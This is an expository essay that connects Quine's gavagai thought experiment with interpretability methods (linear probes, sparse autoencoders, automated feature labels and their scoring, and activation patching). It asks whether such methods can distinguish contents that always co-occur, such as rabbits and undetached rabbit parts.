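# Can interventions inside a neural network tell apart contents that always occur together?

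## The question: rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by finding the mechanisms inside it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "rabbit", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the settings of that arithmetic on many examples until the outputs come out right. Researchers can read every intermediate number, and they can change any of them and let the remaining steps run. Based on such work, they say that particular internal states represent things such as a curve, a colour or the Golden Gate Bridge.

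Some of these claims face a difficulty that philosophers have discussed since 1960. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet, and a momentary phase of a rabbit's life. No photograph shows one of these without the others. So if a state in a network becomes active for exactly the photographs that show rabbits, it is not obvious what would make it represent rabbits rather than attached rabbit parts or rabbit phases. The question is whether a researcher could alter the network's states to find out which one it represents.

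### Gavagai

The example comes from a thought experiment about translation in *Word and Object*, by the American philosopher Quine (1960). A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a provisional translation. The linguist can't test it by waiting for the speaker to volunteer more remarks. Suppose the language has one word for animals, one for white things and one for rabbits. The speaker offers only one of them at a time, so the linguist never hears two on the same occasion, even though all three are true of a white rabbit. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

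Quine used this procedure to define stimulus meaning. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the class that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. A stimulation is, roughly, a pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a short period. Quine chose stimulations over rabbits because a good counterfeit rabbit would prompt the same assent. The linguist's translation of "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" is acceptable, for whole one-word sentences, if the two have the same stimulus meaning. In practice the match is only approximate, since a local who saw rabbits nearby earlier may assent after seeing only a twitch in the grass.

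Agreement between the two sentences does not show that the words apply to the same things. "Gavagai" might be true of rabbits. It might instead be true of rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of rabbits, or of undetached rabbit parts. Under all three translations the speaker would assent in the same situations. Pointing does not help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part of it and at its present stage, and a finger aimed at the ear is still aimed at a rabbit. (Quine added two stranger candidates, the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up and the abstract universal rabbithood.)

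Quine argued that a linguist cannot find out whether "gavagai" means rabbits or rabbit parts by pointing at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The linguist must first know which native expression means "the same", and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for "gavagai". A rival translator who prefers rabbit parts can read the expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the speaker's answers will fit that reading too. In practice, linguists settle the matter by assuming that the native is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits".

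Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014) argue in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* that Quine's real concern was candidate meanings that always apply to the same stimuli, since no run of examples can eliminate them. This reading seems right, though the problem is often retold as one of too many possibilities. *Concept Alignment* (2024), which presents the argument to readers in AI, speaks of an infinite number of referents that all fit the speaker's behaviour. Blythe and colleagues modelled an ideal learner who hears a word many times and keeps only the candidate meanings that have come up every time. This learner can find the right meaning even among infinitely many candidates, provided that it finds some more plausible than others and that every wrong candidate has some chance of not coming up on a given occasion. "Undetached rabbit part" has no such chance if the learner considers everything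 that fits the scene. Like Quine, Blythe and colleagues respond by counting "rabbit" as the more plausible guess. That is hard to reject when the speaker is human, but it needs an argument when applied to a network, because nothing guarantees that a network sorts the world as people do.

### States in a network and what they are about

Quine thought that looking into the speaker's head would be "inappropriate even if feasible". He was interested in the usage that a society teaches its members, and one person's neural wiring reflects that person's private history. Interpretability researchers can look inside a neural network, and they want to understand its wiring.

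A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. In the simplest design, a unit (or "neuron") multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that photograph. Units that receive the same numbers form a layer, and their activations are the numbers that the next layer receives. The last layer produces the output.

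A single activation tells us very little. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that a value of 0.42 at neuron 456 means nothing at all. But this doesn't rule out interpreting networks, because researchers compare a unit's activations over thousands of inputs and look for what the inputs that strongly activate it have in common. They also study combinations of units. The activations of a layer with a thousand units can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space gives each unit a weight for adding up their activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that early work on image networks found units that seemed to stand for red or for a vertical edge. Many researchers now suspect that networks instead spread such information over many units, along directions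 that are nearly at right angles to one another.

Williams and colleagues follow philosophers in using "representation" for a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A state that represents something must therefore do more than vary with it. A direction that happened to track rabbits would not qualify if no later layer used it.

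A vehicle is a physical state that represents something, such as a unit or a direction in a layer's activations. Its content is what it represents, for example that a rabbit is present. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, as Williams and colleagues complain. This ambiguity is a problem here because a researcher can precisely identify a vehicle, measure it and switch it off, and still be unsure of its content.

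Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. Causal theories, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, start from the idea that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox seen at an odd angle or a papier-mâché dog may also cause it, and in every ordinary case so does the image of the dog on the retina. A causal theorist has to explain why the state means *dog* and not *dog or fox* or *retinal projection of a dog*. In each of these puzzles, the rival causes can occur separately. Foxes appear without dogs, and an experimenter could project a dog's image into an eye with no dog in the room. A rabbit and its undetached parts can't be separated in this way.

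### How tightly two things can go together

The weakest kind of co-occurrence holds only in the examples a network has learned from. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately created such a case. They trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using the output of an early layer of an existing image network. They chose the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

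The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. Twelve students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and ten trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw which regions of each image had driven the prediction, 25 mentioned snow and three still trusted the classifier. The sample was small and the students were not typical users, but the classifier's use of snow was never in doubt, since the two mistakes already showed it.

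Demichelis sees the inscrutability of reference in this classifier, which treats "wolf" as a name for snow because nothing indicates otherwise. The comparison fits the training set but not Quine's problem, because a single wolf on grass can show whether "wolf" names wolves or snow, and the gavagai case has no equivalent observation.

Two properties can occur together by accident or, more strongly, by natural law. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) used probability to distinguish the two cases in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On his definition, a signal carries the information that a thing is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. Suppose that all the spheres in a creature's surroundings happen to be plastic. One of the creature's neural states could depend on a thing's being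 spherical without depending in the same way on its being plastic, and so carry the first piece of information without the second. When a law connects two conditions, a signal that carries information about one can carry information about both. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, its sound carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button.

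Even when a law of nature makes two contents occur together, an image can separate them. If the sun is the only light and there are no mirrors, a post's shadow falls on the side away from the sun. In unedited photographs of such scenes, a network state that responds to a low sun on the left will therefore occur with one that responds to a shadow on the right. But anyone with drawing software can make an image in which the shadow points towards the sun, and test which of the two a state responds to. The test is imperfect because the network was not trained on such images and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

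The strongest link between two contents is a necessary one. No software can draw a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles and four sides, or a scene that contains a rabbit but no part of a rabbit. Dretske's definition can't distinguish contents linked in this way. If two conditions hold in exactly the same possible situations, they are equally probable given any evidence, so a signal that carries the information that one holds also carries the information that the other does. He accepted the general point in milder cases. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

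### Same bearers and same scenes

The triangle example differs from the rabbit example in a way that matters for any experiment. Two properties are necessarily coextensive if they must belong to exactly the same things. Being a triangle (a figure with three angles) and being a trilateral (a figure with three sides) are necessarily coextensive, but a machine could respond to the angles and ignore the sides.

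Two different kinds of thing are necessarily co-present if one never occurs without the other. A rabbit's ear is an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit, since it weighs less than the rabbit and occupies a different place. So "is a rabbit" and "is an undetached rabbit part" are far from coextensive. A rabbit stage also differs from a rabbit, because it lasts for a moment while the rabbit may live for years. But *containing a rabbit* and *containing an undetached rabbit part* are properties of whole scenes, and a scene has one if and only if it has the other.

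Quine makes the same kind of distinction between sentences and terms. As a one-word sentence, "Gavagai" is about the whole scene, and its translation is as secure as evidence can make it, but as a term it applies to objects, and its translation is uncertain. Interpreting a state in a network raises a similar problem. A state that only signals that a rabbit is present works like the sentence. Whether anything in the network works like the term depends on what other states it combines with, such as one that marks a particular region of the image as the object in question.

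### Does any input separate the rabbit cases?

The claim that no input shows a rabbit without the alternatives sounds obvious, and some awkward inputs put it under strain.

A severed ear on a table is a rabbit part in the sense that a wheel in a scrapyard is a car part. The scene contains no rabbit, no undetached rabbit part and no present stage of a rabbit. If a state becomes active in response to the ear, either it has misfired on all three readings or its content is broader, such as *rabbit part, attached or not*. The ear therefore distinguishes rabbits from rabbit parts in general, but not from undetached rabbit parts. Quine's word "undetached" excludes parts like the ear. Borderline cases don't distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts either. If an accident removes so much of a rabbit that people stop calling the remainder a rabbit, the remaining parts stop being parts of a rabbit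 at the same point.

A photograph of a rabbit behind a log with only one ear showing doesn't separate *a rabbit is there* from *an undetached rabbit part is there*. Only a part is in view, but the rabbit is there too, so both descriptions are true. Any view of a rabbit from one side also shows only part of it. If a prankster had fixed a detached ear to the back of the log and there were no rabbit, the photograph might be the same, pixel for pixel, but both descriptions would be false. The photograph can therefore only make the descriptions probable, and it makes them equally probable.

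The close-up of fur is the best of the three attempts. Suppose the frame contains only a patch of a living rabbit's flank. If "present" means "wholly inside the frame", an undetached rabbit part is present and a rabbit is not, and a network could certainly learn to respond only to whole rabbits. But this comparison changes the meaning of "present". The proper rival to *a whole rabbit is in the frame* is *all the parts of a rabbit are in the frame, still joined*, and no photograph separates those. The proper rival to *an undetached part is at least partly in the frame* is *a rabbit is at least partly in the frame*, and the close-up satisfies both. So the claim holds, provided both hypotheses use the same standard of presence.

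Close-ups do eliminate some candidates that people sometimes add to the list. Demichelis suggests that "gavagai" might refer to the rabbit's ears, its whiskers or its entire head. If what counts is being visible in the picture, a picture of the hindquarters separates each of these from the rabbit. Only rabbit parts of any kind, "all and sundry" in Quine's phrase, cannot be separated from the rabbit this way.

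Because rabbit stages follow one another in time, a ten-second film of a single rabbit shows one rabbit but a succession of stages. At every instant, however, a rabbit is present if and only if a rabbit stage is, so no frame or sequence of frames shows one without the other.

### Coarse and fine content

The coarse content of a representation is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two descriptions can differ in coarse content even if they apply to exactly the same actual things. Quine's example was an American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one face and a buffalo on the other. All real Indian nickels are buffalo nickels and the reverse, but one can imagine a coin with the Indian's head and a different design on the back. In that situation "Indian nickel" might be true of the coin and "buffalo nickel" false, so the two descriptions differ in coarse content.

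*A rabbit is present* and *an undetached rabbit part is present* are true in exactly the same possible situations, so they have the same coarse content. The same goes for *this figure has three angles* and *this figure has three sides*. Fine content can differ even between sentences that are true in the same situations. Thoughts seem to need fine content, because someone can work out that a figure has three angles without thinking about its sides.

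A sceptic can deny that there is any fine content. On that view, a state that is active for all and only rabbit scenes has one content, which English expresses in several ways, so there is nothing further to discover. This position is consistent for triangles but harder to maintain for rabbits, because the difference between the rabbit contents also appears at the coarse level once the state is part of a thought about a particular thing. Said of a rabbit's ear, *that is an undetached rabbit part* is true and *that is a rabbit* is false. The sceptic therefore still has to say which of these the network could represent, if either.

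Suppose a researcher knows, for every possible input, the value of a state S in some network and the output that follows. Suppose also that S is active for all and only the inputs that show a rabbit. This is an idealisation, since real units are messier. By the argument above, everything the researcher knows fits all three contents equally well. Separating two contents means giving evidence that S has one of them and not the other. Could that evidence come from facts about the inside of the network, such as how earlier layers compute S, what later layers do with it, and what changes when someone overwrites its value? If so, could it ever settle which fine content S has?

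Looking inside a network might help because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a network can usually perform a given task by many different algorithms. Two networks that respond identically to every photograph could still differ in how they arrive at their answers, and a complete record of inputs and outputs would not reveal the difference. But the internal facts might not settle the question either. Quine's rival translator met every new answer from the native speaker by retranslating some neighbouring word, and a rival interpreter of a network might respond to new evidence by reinterpreting neighbouring states. Quine himself went further and denied that all the physical facts together settle what a term refers to. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, is more hopeful. He starts from conscious experience, where a state of seeing a red square could not equally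 be one of seeing a green triangle. He then argues, from experiments on networks trained to classify handwritten digits, that the pattern of connections within a network can encode content just as unambiguously.

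## What probes and feature labels can show

Researchers usually begin by comparing a network's internal states with its inputs while the network runs as normal. If they already have a property in mind, they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a layer's activations. Otherwise, they can use an algorithm to find thousands of directions in the layer and have a language model write a short label for each.

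### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of an image network carries information about rabbits. People look through 10,000 photographs and mark each one 1 if it shows a rabbit and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher runs every photograph through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the layer's activations as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe then computes

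p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each unit, w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. p estimates the probability that the photograph shows a rabbit. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and changes them in small steps, so that p moves towards 1 for the photographs marked 1 and towards 0 for the others. The probe's accuracy is the share of photographs from outside the training set that it classifies correctly. The weights w also define a direction in the layer's activation space, which people are tempted to call the network's "rabbit direction".

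High accuracy means that the layer's activations differ between rabbit photographs and other photographs in a way that a weighted sum can detect. It doesn't mean that later layers use the difference, or even that the network learned anything. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information from random features, and warns that a non-linear probe may score well by memorising surface patterns. A photograph's pixels are enough to determine whether it shows a rabbit, so a large enough probe could learn to detect rabbits by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the general result that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so accuracy is uninformative without a baseline.

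Hewitt and Liang proposed such a baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked with language, where a typical probe identifies a word's part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random category that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the categories are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this as the standard definition. A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random categories has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success may come from its own learning rather than from what the network represents. Probes on the two layers of ELMo, an early language model, were almost equally accurate at parts of speech but differed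 greatly in selectivity. Probes on the second layer were about as accurate as a random baseline but much more selective.

Selectivity helps to show that the information comes from the layer, but not what the information is about. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out that a probe only indicates that the activations encode some property correlated with the one the researcher chose. The probe may be responding to the grass that most of the rabbits sit on, as the wolf classifier responded to snow. The remedy is to add photographs of rabbits without grass and grass without rabbits.

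No such remedy exists for undetached rabbit parts. If the researcher had told people to mark photographs that show an undetached rabbit part, they would have produced the same 10,000 ones and zeros. The training procedure uses only the activations and the marks, so from the same starting point it would produce the same probe, with the same weights, under either instruction. Demichelis describes training on labelled examples as teaching by pointing. Probes are trained this way, and their training has the same limitation that Quine found in pointing at rabbits.

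A researcher could use a finer probe to estimate, from the activations for one small patch of a photograph, whether that patch shows part of a rabbit. Its success would show that the layer carries information about where the rabbit's body is. But people would label patches the same way for "an undetached part of a rabbit is in this patch" and "a rabbit is at least partly in this patch".

### Training a sparse autoencoder

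Probes find only what researchers look for. Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of properties. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few items in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers developed them because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler factors. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find these features.

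Let x be the list of activations for one input. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into one number z_j for each dictionary item j, and most of these numbers are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each item's direction d_j by its number and adds the results, usually with a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

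averaged over many inputs. The term on the left is the squared error of the reconstruction. The term on the right is the total size of the numbers used, and λ sets how much that size counts against accuracy.

A small example shows why this favours short descriptions. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 4). If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly with the numbers 3 and 4, which makes the right-hand term 7. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can rebuild them with the single number 5, which lowers the term to 5. So if the activations often point that way, training will tend to add that direction to the dictionary.

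Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 items for every unit, which gave 73,728 items for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. They trained this dictionary on 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and let between 80 and 320 items be active at a time.

No term in the formula refers to rabbits, rabbit parts or anything else outside the network. If a layer's activations shift in a particular direction whenever a rabbit is in view, training may well give that direction its own dictionary item. That item is a candidate vehicle for content, though a different training run may yield a different dictionary. The content has to come from elsewhere, in practice from a label.

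### Writing and scoring labels

Labeling 73,728 items by hand is impractical. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the automated method that most later work follows and applied it to single units, or neurons, in the language model GPT-2 XL.

1. GPT-4, a stronger model, receives passages of text on which the neuron was most active, together with the neuron's activation on every token. It writes a short label.
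2. A simulator, which is also a language model, receives the label and a set of passages without the activations. It predicts the activation on each token, from 0 to 10.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The correlation is Pearson's r. For actual activations a_i with mean ā, and predictions p_i with mean p̄, it is

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (p_i − p̄)² )

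The score equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Most labels scored poorly. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), about 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

Later researchers introduced scores that take less compute and need only yes or no answers. In detection, a model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature was active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. Korznikov and colleagues used a version of detection. GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 passages that strongly activated the feature, and a separate copy of it classified 100 more passages, half of which had activated the feature. The score was the share it classified correctly.

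### Why "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" get the same score

All these scores depend on only two lists, the actual activations and the scorer's predictions. If the scorer applies each label correctly, it predicts 1 for scenes where the label is true and 0 for scenes where it is false. Two labels that are true in the same scenes then get the same predictions and therefore the same score, whether that score is a correlation, an accuracy or anything else computed from the two lists.

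One example involves a feature in an image network and six photographs, three of which show a white rabbit. A label counts as true of a photograph if the thing it names is at least partly in the frame.

| Photograph | Activation | "Rabbit" | "Undetached rabbit part" | "White furry animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rabbit on a lawn | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White rabbit in a hutch | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
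| White rabbit's head, close up | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White cat | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.757 |

The mean activation is about 0.417, and the mean prediction under "rabbit" is 0.5. The numerator of the formula is 1.15. The two sums under the square root are about 0.908 and 1.5, so r is 1.15 / 1.167, or about 0.985. The calculation for "undetached rabbit part" is identical, so it gives the same r.

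"White furry animal" scores lower because of the cat in the fourth photograph. If that photograph had shown a black dog, all three labels would have scored 0.985, and the researcher would have had no reason to prefer any of them. One well-chosen photograph can therefore rule out "white furry animal", but no photograph can favor "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part". Those two labels always have the same correlation, just as they had the same stimulus meaning for Quine's linguist.

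Graded activations do not settle which label is right, because the researcher can refine both labels to fit them. The close-up produced a lower activation than the rabbit on the lawn, which might suggest that the feature represents whole rabbits. But "rabbit, more strongly when more of it is in view" and "undetached rabbit parts, more strongly when more of them are in view" again predict the same activations.

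Nearly all the evidence on feature labels comes from language models, and a text can mention a rabbit without mentioning its parts. If a feature was active on "ear", "paw" and "tail" in stories about rabbits, but not on "rabbit", it should be labeled "words for rabbit parts" and not "words for rabbits". Inputs can separate those two labels because they concern which words occur. Inputs can't separate the labels "describes a rabbit" and "describes undetached rabbit parts", because every story with a rabbit in it also has undetached rabbit parts in it.

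A real scorer might still give "rabbit" the higher score. It is a language model, and it may not apply both labels correctly. The phrase "undetached rabbit part" might lead it to expect close-ups of ears and noses, so that it predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 1 for the three rabbit photographs and 0 for the rest. The correlation would drop to about 0.75. (Mere caution would not have this effect. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.)

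This preference would not be evidence that the network represents rabbits, because the scorer bases its predictions only on the label and the photograph. If someone invented the six activations without using any network, "rabbit" would still score higher than "undetached rabbit part" by the same margin. The margin reflects associations the scorer learned from human writing, in which people often discuss rabbits and seldom discuss undetached rabbit parts. As with the linguist's preference for "rabbit", applying those associations to a network needs a separate argument.

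### Limits that better test inputs remove

Many labels fail simply because they are wrong about when the feature is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known early test. The researchers sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other strings on which the neuron was active. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fitted its label, and the label covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron was active. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

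These labels were supposed to be the best. Huang and colleagues explain their high scores with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Random passages hardly ever contain "2001", so, as in the white cat example, the test almost never includes the input that would show the label is too broad.

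Different tests catch different mistakes in feature labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that an overly broad label does badly when a model writes new examples from it, because some of those examples won't activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing penalize overly narrow labels more, because these miss passages on which the feature is active. A researcher who wants to rule out "white furry animal" should therefore have a model write about or draw white furry animals rather than rely on a random sample to contain one.

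The test passages may also give away the answer. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small. The software had usually cut each positive example so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of its 17 tokens. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks on the negative examples were placed at random, the rule's balanced accuracy fell to 0.880. A rule that used only the number of marks reached 0.969 and didn't depend on the reconstructed positions.

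The language models rarely seem to have used the ninth token, though only 16 items per model could have revealed it. But a high score can look like a success for the label even when a rule that ignores the label could do better. Chen then built passages cut at random points from ordinary text. On these, the best rule based on position alone had a correlation of 0.015. A commercial scoring model reached 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when each feature got some other feature's label. So the labels did carry information, and the cleaner passages made that visible. Swapping labels works as a control because a random other label is true of different passages. It would not detect a swap of "rabbit" for "undetached rabbit part", because those labels are true of the same passages.

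### Limits that remain however good the inputs are

Some labels describe the inputs accurately but are misleading about the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on three kinds of versions that had learned little or nothing. The first kind had random numbers of a similar size in place of all the trained weights, the second kept only the trained tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back, and the third was the models before training. As a control, they fed an ordinary trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

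A Llama model with 70 billion weights labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The likely explanation is that even a random network turns the token "rabbit" into much the same activations each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that picks it out. "The word rabbit" is then a correct label for that direction. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to be active on one token or a few, while in the trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract features.

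A direction in a random network has no function in producing appropriate behaviour, so it represents nothing on the account that Williams and colleagues adopt. Yet its label can score as well as one from a trained network. Testing the label on more passages would only confirm that it is accurate. Comparing the network with a second one, or examining what the rest of the network does with the state, would reveal the problem.

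Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they restricted the autoencoder instead of altering the network. In one version, they kept every dictionary direction within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can move a long way towards one that fits the data. A stricter version fixed at random which inputs would activate each feature, and about 30% of the features still had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

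Scores based on inputs also don't measure a feature's effect on the model's output. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons in GPT-2 XL with activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another input. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the output about as little as neurons chosen at random. GPT-2 XL and the practice of labelling single neurons are now dated, but newer work on sparse autoencoders has found the same problem. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels match neither the inputs that activate them nor their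 effect on the model's text.

One response is to score labels by their effects, which *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, considers the most rigorous kind of test. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a model write three sets of texts, one while they held the labelled feature at a high value and two while they did the same with random features. GPT-4o mini then read the label and picked the set that matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly were usually better at predicting inputs, while labels based on the tokens the feature makes more likely were usually better in the choice between texts, sometimes by 15 to 30 points. The best labels drew on both. For example, one feature was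 active mainly in sentences about business competition and pushed the model towards the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so its label needed to cover both. The researchers call their output test fairly noisy.

In a related test from *Circuit Insights* (2025), researchers raise, reverse or remove a feature's activation, and a judge decides whether the labelled concept becomes more or less frequent in the text. A label can pass this test at one strength and fail at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top passages. Without any change, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. When they added the feature's direction at a strength of 500, about a third of the typical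 size of the layer's activations, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At a strength of 1,000, the disclaimers were gone. This case is weak evidence because only a minority of the answers at 500 were fully coherent, but the researchers found a clearer switch in Gemma 2 2B.

These tests are an improvement for finding out what a feature does, and they can expose wrong labels that no set of passages would. It is less clear that they can distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". Suppose that raising a feature makes a model write about rabbits, while raising two random features makes it write about taxes and trains. A judge given the label "rabbit" would pick the rabbit stories, and so would a judge given "undetached rabbit part", provided that the judge understood the phrase. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes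 that an explanation should get credit in proportion to the correct predictions it makes about the effects of interventions. By that standard, the two labels get different credit only if they predict different results for some change inside the network.

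## What changing a network's internal states adds

Probes and labels do not change the network. To find out what a state does, researchers change it and see how the output changes. The usual procedure is activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It takes two inputs and three runs of the network.

### Patching one state

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks.

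1. In the source run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher stores the activations of one component, such as a layer.
2. In the base run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the component's activations with the stored ones. All later layers compute from the new values.

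If the answer changes to "Paris", the component matters to how the model recalls where a landmark is. One patch is seldom very informative, so researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers, positions in the sentence and pairs of sentences, as *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to the method for non-experts, explains.

A patch can also move the answer part of the way. A common measure is the log odds, here the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Paris" to the probability of "Rome". Suppose it is −4 in the base run and 4 in the source run. Replacing the whole input then moves it by 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls this change the total effect. A patch that moves the log odds from −4 to 2 has an effect of 6, or 75% of the total.

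### Colour and shape

Patching can settle a question that probes can't. Imagine a small network whose training pictures are all red squares or blue circles. It has to answer A for a red square and B for a blue circle. It has two hidden units. Unit 1 responds to the redness of the pixels and takes the value 1 for red and 0 for blue. Unit 2 responds to corners and takes the value 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The log odds of A over B are

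z = 4u₁ + 0.2u₂ − 2.1

where u₁ and u₂ are the two activations, and the network answers A when z is positive.

The two units always agree on the training pictures, so a probe for colour and a probe for shape will be identical and always correct. The probes can't show whether the network's answer depends on unit 1 or unit 2, but the patched runs can.

| Run | u₁ | u₂ | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
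| Base: red square | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | A |
| Source: blue circle | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | B |
| Red square, with u₁ from the source | 0 | 1 | −1.9 | B |
| Red square, with u₂ from the source | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | A |

Going from the red square to the blue circle lowers z by 4.2. Unit 1 accounts for 4.0 of this and unit 2 for 0.2, so the answer depends mostly on unit 1. The effects add up exactly to the total because this network's output is a weighted sum.

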